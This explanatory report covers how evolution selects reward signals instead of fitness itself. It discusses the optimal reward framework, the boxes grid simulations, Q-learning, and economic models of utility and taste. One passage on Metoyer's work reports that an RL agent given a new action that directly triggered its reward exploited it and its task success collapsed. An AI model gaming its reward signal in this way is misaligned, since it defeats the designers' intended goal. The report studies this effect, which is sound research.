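# Why evolution shapes reward signals rather than fitness itself, and what this implies for designing rewards for artificial agents

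## Fitness, reward signals and the outcomes they serve

Animals learn from pleasure, pain, taste and curiosity. Each of these depends on a reward signal, an event in the brain that makes the animal more likely to repeat what it has just done, or less likely in the case of pain. Natural selection shaped the machinery that produces these signals because animals that learned from them left more descendants than animals that learned from something else, but the signals do not measure how many descendants an animal leaves. Engineers who train artificial agents by reward face a related problem in deciding which events to reward, and whether to reward the result they want or something that leads to it.

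The taste of sugar is a simple example. Ripe fruit is high in energy, and over many generations, animals that ate energy-rich food survived and bred better than those that passed it over. A monkey eating a fig doesn't know this history. It tastes the sweetness and returns to the tree over the following weeks.

This example involves four different things. The monkey's *fitness* is the expected contribution of its genes to later generations. The *outcome* is the state of the world that the reward serves to bring about, here a body supplied with energy. The *reward signal* is the sweetness its brain registers from moment to moment, which changes what the monkey does later. The fourth is what the monkey learns to seek, which is one particular tree.

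Reward signals, the outcomes they serve and fitness usually occur together, but they can occur separately. A well-fed mule gets the outcome, energy, but it is sterile and can't have descendants. Rats drink more of a saccharin solution than of plain water and will run a maze to get it, but saccharin passes through the body chemically unchanged, so they get the sweet signal without the energy. Outside the laboratory, sweetness is a fairly good guide to calories, and Swithers and Davidson, two psychologists at Purdue University, suggest that animals may use it to predict how much energy a food contains.

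### What natural selection acts on

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Genes whose carriers reproduce more become more common. Fitness is an expected quantity because luck also affects reproduction. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it breeds, the two still had the same fitness. An animal can also spread its genes by helping its relatives, which carry copies of many of them. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton introduced *inclusive fitness*, which adds to an individual's own reproduction its effects on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by how closely related they are. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that leads its carrier to give up one offspring so that a sister can raise three more will tend to spread, because 3 × ½ is greater than 1. In *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*,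 Collins et al. (2016) list inclusive fitness among biologists' explanations of altruism, along with reciprocal altruism (help that the other party later returns) and group selection. Below, "descendants" is shorthand for inclusive fitness.

Fitness explains why reward exists, but not what reward does from moment to moment. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, distinguishes reward's distal function, gene propagation, from its proximal functions, which are learning, approach, choice and pleasure. An experimenter can observe these proximal functions in a living animal, or at least infer them from its behaviour.

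### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a learner can improve by trial and error when its feedback is a number. At each time step, the learner is in some *state*, meaning its situation as far as it can tell, and takes an *action*. It then receives a reward signal, which may be zero, and enters a new state that depends partly on the action. The *reward function* is the rule that turns events into these numbers. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward over the long run.

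"The long run" needs a definition. Most methods add up all future rewards but give the later ones less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 in its simulations. At that value, a reward delayed by a hundred steps has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

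The *value function* is the learner's estimate of G from each state. Suppose that eating a fig yields a reward of 1, that γ is 0.9 and that there are no other rewards. The branch from which the monkey can eat the fig with its next action has a value of 1. The place one step further back has a value of 0.9, and the place before that 0.81. Neither of those places yields a reward itself, but a monkey that always moves towards higher value will reach the fig.

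The learner forms these estimates from experience. After each step, it compares its estimate of the old state's value with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the new state, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that sum. The difference is called a reward prediction error. *Dopamine reward prediction error coding* (Schultz, 2016) reports that most dopamine neurons in the midbrains of humans, monkeys and rodents signal such an error, and that more reward than predicted activates them. Their activity is therefore a poor measure of how much sugar an animal has eaten, since it would hardly change when a monkey got a fig it fully expected.

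The mathematics of reinforcement learning does not specify what should count as rewarding. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a well-posed problem needs only some bounded function from states to numbers, which the theory takes as given. He regards this as an advantage because the same methods then serve very different problems. But the theory therefore cannot explain why sugar should yield a reward and bark none. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, still count the origin of rewards among the things the framework leaves unexplained. They trace it to engineers' decisions in artificial systems and ultimately to evolution in animals.

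### Where reward signals arise

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, an agent and its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back states and rewards. A component of the environment called the critic computes the rewards. Applied to an animal, the diagram suggests that rewards come from outside the animal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the framework from 2009, consider this seriously misleading and redraw the diagram.

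They divide the environment into an external part, which is the world outside the animal, and an internal part, which is everything inside the animal except the component that learns from reward. The internal environment includes the animal's muscles, hormones and blood sugar level, as well as the critic, which is part of the nervous system. The theory's "agent" is only the component that learns. It makes a decision, the muscles turn the decision into movement, the senses register what follows, and the critic produces a reward signal from the result. Every reward signal therefore arises inside the animal, including the signals that a fig sets off.

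Singh and colleagues adopt Schultz's distinction between a reward, which is the thing or event that an animal returns for, such as a fig, and a reward signal, which is the activity of certain neurons in its brain. Ordinary speech uses "reward" for both. Schultz also notes that the eye has receptors for light and the tongue has receptors for taste, but no sense organ has receptors for reward. The brain assigns value to an object, and that value can change while the object stays the same.

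Hunger quickly changes how rewarding food is. In *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats*, Beck and Ellis let rats press a bar for sugar solutions and for water. Hunger made sucrose more reinforcing, and thirst did the same for water. In the first pair of intervals, hungry rats pressed on average 27.9 times for a 54 per cent sucrose solution and 7.8 times for water. Beck and Ellis took the speed of the effect as further evidence that taste mattered. Barto describes a related experiment by Mollenauer from 1971, in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When Mollenauer tested them without first depriving them of food, they ran more slowly at once, without having to learn from repeated meals that food was now worth less to them.

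### Primary and learned reward

A *primary reward*, such as sweetness for a monkey, produces a reward signal because of how the animal evolved. A *secondary reward*, such as a fig tree, becomes rewarding during the animal's life by predicting a primary reward or another secondary one. In reinforcement learning terms, primary reward comes from the reward function and secondary reward comes from the value function, because a rise in the learner's prediction of future reward itself works as a reward.

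In an experiment Garvin Holman published in 1968, hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, and Holman then infused liquid food directly into their stomachs (recounted in Sclafani, 2016, *Ingestive Classics*). The rats came to prefer that flavour, although the drink had no calories and the food bypassed the tongue. So sweetness cannot be the only signal by which animals learn what to eat. Something that happens after swallowing also contributes, and a flavour can acquire value by being paired with it.

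Singh and colleagues expect the reward function and the value function to hold different kinds of information. In one of their simulations, food and water are always present, but their locations change from one lifetime to the next. A reward function that has to work across all these lifetimes can depend on hunger and thirst. It cannot usefully favour a fixed location, such as the north-east corner, so each agent has to learn where the food is. Barto allows that in nature a specific place might become rewarding in itself if generation after generation had found food there.

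Few people would dispute that food, water and sex are primary rewards, but the case for curiosity had to be argued. In his influential drive theory, the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour to needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through secondary rewards. On his view, an animal explores because exploring has led to food or safety before. Yet hungry rats will, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window, and Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any food or water as a reward.

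Singh and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting a possible defence of Hull, that all these animals had learned earlier in life that new things lead to reward. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they can have had the many pairings of exploration with food that the theory requires. Second, a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward follows it again from time to time, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps its power without such renewal. The second reason is probably stronger, because a newborn's first explorations might be fixed behaviour that does not depend on reward. Persistence also supports counting sweetness as a primary reward, since hungry rats keep working for saccharin even though no calories follow.

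Singh and colleagues therefore place curiosity among the primary rewards, though it differs from hunger. In a 1959 paper that Barto discusses at length, Robert White objected to simply adding a curiosity drive to Hull's list. Exploration does not correct a deficit in the body's tissues and has no climax comparable to a meal, and an exploring animal often seeks more stimulation, whereas a hungry one seeks relief. Curiosity also depends heavily on the internal environment, because whether something is new or surprising depends on what the animal remembers.

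This report uses "primary" to mean built in by evolution. Schultz reserves the word for food, drink and reproduction, whether or not the animal had to learn that a given food was good, so he classes novelty and exploration as non-primary. He still agrees with Singh and colleagues about how these rewards work. Mice in the wild repeatedly climb into running wheels and run for no other benefit, and he holds that such activities can become rewarding without being paired with another reward.

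### Why not want descendants?

Economists describe what people want using utility, a number for how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Since evolutionary success means having successful descendants, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask, "why do people have utility for anything else?" They also ask, more mildly, why evolution didn't just give people utilities for steak and salad that matched the evolutionary benefit of eating each, and leave them to work out what to do. Actual desires are odder than that, since a person may crave the cashews in a bowl on the table but be content to leave cashews in the pantry.

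Animals find mating rewarding, and Schultz counts care for offspring as rewarding too. But the monkey finds figs sweet and a new stretch of forest interesting whether or not they lead to more descendants. A *fitness-based reward* would instead be a reward function that rewards the animal exactly when it gains fitness. Sugar would then have no appeal of its own, and the monkey would eat figs only because it had discovered, by reasoning or by trial and error, that eating them eventually leads to more descendants.

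On paper, a reward based on fitness looks like the better design. An animal that maximised it would, by definition, have as much fitness as its behaviour could secure. Any other reward function could lead the animal to pursue the wrong thing, as when a rat seeks out saccharin. Why, then, do animals not simply want descendants, if selection depends on them?

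## Two nested searches: choosing a reward and learning from it

Natural selection acts on whole lives, and a reward function affects fitness indirectly, through learning. The rewards change what an animal learns, which changes how it behaves, and its behaviour over a lifetime changes how many descendants it leaves. In 2009 Singh and colleagues framed this process as a search problem, which they extended the following year. In their framework, a reward for having descendants is one candidate among many, and an animal that learns from some other reward may leave more descendants than one that learns from that reward.

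### The optimal reward function

The definition fits on one line:

r∗ = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], with E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, that algorithm's settings and the way the agent represents its situation. R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and A(r) is the agent when it learns from one of them, r. E is an environment, and P gives the probability that the agent is born into each possible environment. Putting A(r) into E produces a history h, the record of everything the agent observed and did during its life. Chance affects both the environment and the agent's choices, so many histories are possible, and ⟨A(r), E⟩ is their distribution. The fitness function F gives each history a single score. The symbol 𝔼 means the average of that score over environments and histories, and "arg max" picks out the reward function with the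 highest average, which is the optimal reward function r∗.

The agent learns only from the rewards that r produces, never from F(h), and r can respond to events that don't affect fitness. Because F scores the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes, a reward that leads to perfect behaviour only late in life will score badly.

The best reward depends on the agent and on how long it lives. Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), showed this with a simulated world of worms and fish. A worm was worth 0.04 points and easy to get. A fish was worth 1 point, but the agent first had to pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it. These rules stayed the same while the agent's lifespan varied. When the agent had up to 25,000 steps to live, the best reward function led it to get almost all its points from worms. With 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function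 led it to catch fish.

### The procedure as a loop

To find a good reward function by simulation, Singh and colleagues used a procedure that amounts to the following:

1. Pick a reward function from the set.
2. Draw an environment at random.
3. Reset the learner's estimates, so that it starts life knowing nothing about this environment.
4. Let it live out its life, learning from the chosen reward.
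5. Score that life with the fitness function.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times and average the scores.
7. Do the same for every other reward function and keep the one with the highest average.

In step 4, the inner search, the learner looks for a good policy. The outer search compares reward functions. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) explain in *Strong Mitigation* that the policy search has to run inside the reward search because a policy is good or bad only relative to some reward function, so the learner needs a reward function before it can look for a good policy.

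In nature, the outer search takes generations and the inner one takes a single lifetime, a contrast that *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also draws. Engineers now run a similar loop using language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how a language model writes reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results.

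### Why the best reward cannot do worse

The set R must include a fitness-based reward. If fitness were the number of children, such a reward could be 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. Since this reward is in R, the best reward in R must do at least as well.

This guarantee holds for every agent and every distribution of environments, and it needs no experiment to establish it. A simulation in which the best reward only matched the fitness-based one would be no evidence for or against it. The empirical questions are how much better the best reward does and why. Bratman and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited abilities in its environment does equally well with either reward, so any gain must come from the agent's limits.

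The guarantee concerns the true average, which a simulation can only estimate. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) ran a small outer search over twelve numbers that controlled four built-in drives: to see new views, pick things up, drop them, and open or close doors and boxes. He scored each candidate by its average success rate during training, using three training runs on each of two tasks. He tried two search methods. With the one that moved towards promising candidates, the top candidate scored 0.707 in the search but 0.587 on ten fresh runs per task, and the other two finalists' scores fell as well. Metoyer suggests a winner's curse, in which the top candidate in a noisy ranking is there partly by luck. However, all three finalists from the other method, which drew candidates at random, scored higher on the fresh runs, so luck in the selection may not fully explain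 the changes in score.

The guarantee also covers only the environments in P, so a reward that is the best of its set there can do badly when the agent gains one new action. Metoyer took the reward that his first method had selected and gave the agent an action that had not existed during the search. The action set all the agent's needs to zero and gave it the reward for satisfying them. On one of the training tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than for agents that received only the task's own reward.

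Finally, the guarantee doesn't account for the computation needed to search for a reward. Bratman and colleagues call it "weak mitigation" when a better reward merely exists, and "strong mitigation" when a designer with limited computing power gains by using some of it to find that reward. They demonstrate strong mitigation in some simple simulated worlds and in the board game Othello, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. They add that the search effort matters less if the agent uses the reward for a long time. This suggests that the effort is less of an obstacle for evolution, since many generations can inherit a reward function once it has spread.

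### What the reward captures and what the learner finds out

The reward function should encode what all environments have in common, and the value function should encode what is particular to one, because only the outer search compares many environments. No animal lives in enough of them to find out what they share.

The agent's memory, learning algorithm and blind spots are the same in every environment, so a reward function can depend on them as reliably as on hunger. In a foraging experiment by Singh and colleagues, the best reward function rewarded the agent largely for actions it had not taken recently. This may explain how evolution could build in curiosity even though what is new differs from one animal to the next. In every environment, the reward can depend on the animal's record of what it has already encountered.

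In a modest test of whether a searched reward generalizes, Metoyer tried the selected reward on a third task that had played no part in the search. Agents learned more with it than with the task's own reward alone, a simple bonus for novelty, or the best reward from his random search. But only 4 of 20 agents solved the task with it, while all 20 solved it with a reward from his earlier work. That earlier reward already contained information about the task, because he had specified by hand that only picking up keys and opening the initially locked door should count.

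### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the framework in a 6-by-6 grid. Barriers divide the grid into four 3-by-3 rooms, with gaps for the agent to pass through. Two identical boxes stand in two of the four corners, which makes six possible layouts. The layout is chosen at random for each life and then stays fixed. The agent can move north, south, east or west, although a move sometimes fails. It can also open a box or eat.

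When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes. To get the food, the agent has to eat during the half-open step, immediately after opening the box. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step, or after ten steps on average, and then contains food again. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry at all other times. Each meal adds 1 to its fitness, and nothing else does.

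The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each step, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with probability ε it acts at random. All entries start close to zero. Singh and colleagues tried a range of values of α and ε for each reward function and used the best result, so a reward function was less likely to lose only because its settings were unsuitable.

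The agent observed its position, its hunger, the state of both boxes and whether there was food on its square. Each reward function ignored position and assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the seven possible combinations of hunger and box states. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 such functions, including fitness-based ones that gave one reward when the agent was satiated and a lower reward when it was hungry, whatever the state of the boxes.

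They ran the search under two conditions. In the "constant" condition, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the "step" condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain any fitness until halfway through its life. They averaged fitness over 200 sampled environments. In both conditions, the best reward function earned the agent more meals than the best fitness-based one. The winning functions paid the following amounts:

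| State | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
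| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The fitness-based functions in the table are strong baselines. Their small penalty for hunger encourages exploration. The agent's value estimates all start near zero, so the penalty soon makes an action that hasn't led to food look worse than untried actions. Fitness-based functions that gave exactly zero reward for hunger did much worse, presumably because they didn't encourage exploration in this way.

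In the constant condition, the best reward function gave a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, which amounts to rewarding it for opening the box. In the step condition, the best reward function penalised every hungry state, by 0.01 when a box was half-open and by 0.05 otherwise. The learner chooses actions by comparing them, so a smaller penalty has the same effect as a reward.

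This difference of 0.04 matters most before there is any food. With the best fitness-based reward, each of the first 10,000 steps gives a reward of −0.01 whatever the agent does. All the entries in its table drift towards the same value, −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent learns no preference for boxes over bare floor. With the best reward function, the agent learns where the boxes are in its own grid, how to reach them and how to open them, although they are all empty. When food appears at step 10,000, it still has to discover that eating now works, but it already spends its time opening boxes. From that point its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate. With the fitness-based reward, fitness rises slowly at first and then faster, because the agent is only then learning that opening boxes leads to food.

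The agent with the fitness-based reward mostly waits near one box until it closes, then opens it and eats, while the agent with the best reward runs back and forth between the boxes and eats from both. Averaged over the six layouts, the walk between the boxes takes less than the ten steps a box takes to close, so running brings in more food in most layouts. The agent probably runs because, as the table shows, it gets more reward for a meal when the other box is open, and that box is likely to be open if the agent has just come from it. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make running the better strategy, so the experiment doesn't show how often real environments favour this habit.

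Increasing the reward for opening boxes can lower fitness. Some of the 54,000 reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time than the winning function did, but those agents opened boxes without taking the time to eat, and their fitness was lower.

In the simulation with food and water, drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in a hungry agent. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range around it gave any advantage. Some functions rewarded relief from thirst so much that the agent drank at the expense of eating. An outer process therefore has to find the right event to reward and roughly the right amount of reward.

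### Features, search and fitness chosen by hand

Singh and colleagues decided in advance what a reward function could depend on, a limit that *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) also points out. The search could find a reward for opening boxes only because they had included the state of the boxes as a feature. They also chose which values to try after earlier experiments in the same world. Their result shows that selection can favour a reward for handling objects once a learner is able to have one, but it doesn't explain how a nervous system comes to have a signal for "half-open box".

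The search was also close to exhaustive. If each of the 54,000 functions runs for 200 lives of 10,000 steps, the search takes 108 billion steps for a single setting of α and ε. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, calls the method quite time-consuming, and Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, point to a more sophisticated search method, genetic programming, which breeds new candidates from successful ones. Natural selection doesn't search exhaustively either, since it can act only on the variants that exist in a population. This matters little to the argument, which requires only that some reward functions give their bearers an advantage over others, not that evolution finds the best one.

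The fitness function is a more serious departure from nature. Singh and colleagues wrote it themselves, giving one point per meal, and describe it as a stand-in for reproductive success. In the wild, some animals leave more offspring than others, so the genes that shaped their reward signals become more common without any explicit fitness function. Simulations in which agents are born, breed and die can also work without one.

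The written fitness function also gave the fitness-based reward an advantage. In the grid, each meal counted as a point of fitness, so the agent could register every gain in fitness immediately. An animal can't do this because it has no sense organ that detects its expected contribution to later generations.

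## Why fitness itself is a poor signal to learn from

The nearest thing to fitness that an animal could observe is the number of its offspring. Suppose a monkey's brain produced a reward signal only when its offspring were born. The monkey would have to learn from births alone that figs are worth eating and that snakes are worth avoiding. It would probably fail, because births come late and rarely, depend heavily on luck, and don't reflect what happens to its genes after it dies.

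### Delay, rarity, death and chance

The delay makes it hard to tell which actions helped bring about a birth. Eating a fig may contribute to a birth many months later, after the monkey has done thousands of other things. A standard learner also discounts distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a birth 1,000 steps away has about 0.004 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. A discount factor closer to 1 would give the birth more weight, but the learner would still have to work out which actions had mattered.

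Even an action essential to reproduction usually produces no offspring on a given occasion. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth. Someone who learned the value of sex only from births would get no reward from about 49 encounters out of 50, and would wait nine months for the reward from the other.

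Fitness also depends on events that the animal doesn't live to see, such as whether its offspring survive and breed. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* concludes that fitness is not a reasonable measure for making decisions, because its timescale is longer than the decision-maker's life. Organisms therefore rely on systems that work fast enough for feedback and learning.

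Some mistakes also kill the learner before it can learn from them. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 times and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but almost everyone who eats it falls ill, recovers and avoids it afterwards. Someone who crosses the swamp 500 times has a 61 per cent chance of surviving without seeing any sign of danger. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms, since an inborn fear is most useful when people would otherwise learn from safe encounters that a deadly risk is harmless.

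Births are scarce, and chance makes them harder to learn from. Two monkeys with the same diet may raise very different numbers of young because of disease, weather or predators, so a learner would need to see a great many births to detect a modest effect of diet.

### How many lifetimes it would take

An invented example gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose that monkeys living on one kind of fruit leave 2.0 offspring on average, and monkeys living on another leave 2.2. The number varies from monkey to monkey according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. An observer wants a test that would wrongly find a difference between two equally good fruits only 5 per cent of the time, and would detect this real difference 80 per cent of the time. The number of observations the observer needs for each fruit is roughly

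n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / d²

Here d is the difference between the two averages, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, so the variances are 2.0 and 2.2, and n = 7.84 × (2.0 + 2.2) / 0.2², or about 820. Each observation takes a whole lifetime, so a single monkey can provide only one.

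Now suppose the monkey's body can sense the energy in a meal. The first fruit supplies 1.0 unit per meal and the second 1.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The same formula gives 7.84 × (0.04 + 0.04) / 0.1², or about 63 meals of each fruit. At three meals a day, the monkey could tell the fruits apart in six weeks.

The second fruit is 10 per cent better on both measures. Energy is the less noisy measure, so learning from it takes a thirteenth as many observations, but the frequency of meals is a bigger advantage. Even if the monkey needed 820 meals of each fruit, it would have eaten them within a year and a half. The example assumes, however, that energy is what makes the second fruit better. If that fruit had more energy but harmed the monkey's unborn young, the monkey would learn to prefer it just as quickly.

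Natural selection can act on the difference in offspring because it works across many lifetimes. Suppose each monkey inherited a fixed fruit preference from a single parent. The number of monkeys that preferred the better fruit, relative to the others, would then grow by 10 per cent each generation. Ignoring chance, their share of the population would rise from 1 to 99 per cent in just under a hundred generations.

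Robson and Robalino (2025) give an even simpler example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tied. It commits to the worse option a third of the time. Counting only offspring produced after the commitment, it can expect 1.56, while an individual born with a preference for A can expect 1.67. If the two types start out equally common, the type with the inborn preference will outnumber the other by about 30 to 1 after 50 generations.

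### A reward scaled to expected offspring

An inborn preference for one option over another works only if that option remains better generation after generation. Often the best choice depends on local conditions that change too fast for natural selection to follow. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studied this case as a two-armed bandit problem, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between two options without knowing in advance how much either will yield. Each choice produces some amount of consumption, such as food, and that amount determines the expected number of offspring.

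Robson proved that if an individual's utility from consumption matches the expected rate of offspring, a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities is enough for the individual to adapt to any unknown conditions and do as well as possible. He also proved that an individual following any rule that does as well as possible under all conditions must treat outcomes as if it had this same utility function.

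The utility has to match offspring rather than the amount of food, because twice as much food rarely means twice as many young. Suppose the offspring rate equals the square root of the amount of food. One patch always yields 4 units of food, and another yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second patch yields more food on average, 5 units against 4, but its average offspring rate is only about 1.6, against 2 for the first. An animal whose reward was proportional to the amount of food would learn to choose the wrong patch.

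Robson's survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) considers why an individual shouldn't learn from its number of offspring rather than from its consumption. An individual has so few offspring that it would sometimes pick the wrong option by chance. Learning from consumption reduces or removes these mistakes. The utility function carries information from the lives of many ancestors, none of whom had enough offspring to learn it alone. Robson compares the utility function to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions. A statistical analysis of many complete games could produce such scores, so that the program could judge a position without waiting to see who won.

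Animals can learn well when the payoff is food. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits faced a two-armed bandit. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the maximum theoretical payoff. The experiment supports the part of the argument about learning within a lifetime, but it doesn't show how the birds' taste for food evolved.

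In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson's account of how utility functions evolved ignores important ideas from other evolutionary work. Vromen discusses fast and frugal heuristics, which are simple rules for deciding from a few cues. If animals rely on such rules, they may not need a single scale for comparing everything. The sampling problem would remain, though, because an animal that adjusted its heuristics by counting its young would still have too few young to learn from.

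### When tastes improve on reasoning

People can learn by reasoning about the consequences of an action as well as by trial. Someone who wanted only descendants and understood nutrition perfectly could eat well without enjoying food. Samuelson and Swinkels built a model to find out when such a person would do better with tastes, such as a liking for certain foods.

In their model, an agent can accept or reject a single opportunity, such as a chance to eat. Success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between occasions. For example, a rival may be guarding the food, or a drought may make it dangerous to go without.

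The agent can't observe p and q directly. It receives a signal about each, s_p and s_q, and uses a rule φ to turn each signal into a probability estimate. A higher signal always gives a higher estimate. The crucial restriction is that the agent must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is much more reliable than the other.

Success gives the agent a utility of x, failure gives 0, and the act of accepting gives y, whatever the result. Only the ratio of y to x affects its choices, so Samuelson and Swinkels set x to 1. The agent accepts when

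y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q)

Let δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q) be the agent's estimate of the advantage of accepting, and let Δ = p − q be the true advantage. The agent accepts when δ is greater than −y. If y is zero, it eats only when it believes eating will help it succeed. If y is positive, it has a taste for eating and will eat even when it believes this slightly lowers its chances.

To find the best y, consider a very small increase in it. This changes the agent's decision only when it was almost exactly indifferent, with δ equal to −y. On those occasions it now accepts instead of rejecting, and its chance of success changes on average by the true advantage of accepting. If that average is positive, a higher y improves fitness, and if it is negative, a lower y does. At the best y, neither change helps, so

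E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

This condition requires that when the agent is indifferent, the two choices really are equally good on average. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the average true advantage never falls as the agent's estimate of it rises, which ensures that the condition identifies a maximum.

A y of zero, meaning no taste for the act, meets the condition only if the true advantage averages zero whenever the agent estimates it to be zero. This is true of any agent that interprets its signals correctly. Such an agent will still make some mistakes because its signals are imprecise, but no taste could prevent them. An agent that misinterprets its signals could also satisfy the condition if its errors happened to cancel out exactly where it was indifferent, but almost any small change in the probabilities would upset that balance. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore say that having no taste for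 the act is best if, and "generically" only if, the agent processes its information without error.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, which the agent takes at face value. The true advantage of accepting then averages 1/6 + δ/2. When an agent with no taste for the act is indifferent, it would therefore do better to accept, and the best strength for the taste, y, is 1/3. Working through their figures gives a success rate of 50.0 per cent without the taste and 52.5 per cent with it, while an agent that knew q was 1/3 would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. The taste recovers a little under half of what the agent loses by trusting a worthless signal.

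Changing φ would not help an agent with no taste for the act. As long as it applies the same increasing φ to both signals, it accepts exactly when s_p is higher than s_q. To do better, it would have to know that one signal is less reliable than the other.

The argument holds only if evolution can't provide that knowledge. If evolution could give the agent the right prior beliefs and a separate rule for each kind of signal, an agent that wanted only descendants would do strictly better than one with tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that assuming a single rule for everything is unrealistic, but they need only the weaker claim that a brain has far fewer rules than there are kinds of situation. That claim is plausible, although it doesn't determine how strong any particular taste should be.

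### Why important things may need no taste

In this model, the best taste for an act depends on the errors the agent makes when it is close to indifferent, not on how important the act is. Courtship matters for reproduction, but an agent that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well.

Suppose that when an agent estimates the advantage of accepting at δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If the agent usually estimates 0.6, it is usually too optimistic, because the true advantage then averages 0.4. But when it estimates −0.2, the true advantage averages zero, so the estimate is too pessimistic. The best y is therefore 0.2, even though this pushes a usually optimistic agent further towards accepting.

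If the agent's estimates contain less information, the 0.5 becomes smaller and the best y becomes larger. When the estimates contain almost no information, the best taste is strong enough to override them nearly every time. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but the urge to blink soon becomes too strong to resist, presumably because their ancestors rarely had good reasons not to blink.

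The same reasoning could explain why people crave cashews on the table but happily leave them in the pantry. People may judge fairly well how hard it is to get food, since they can learn about hunting conditions from experience. They are worse at judging whether to eat what is already in front of them, because several years of plenty may still end in famine. Evolution would therefore favor a stronger urge to eat food that is in sight.

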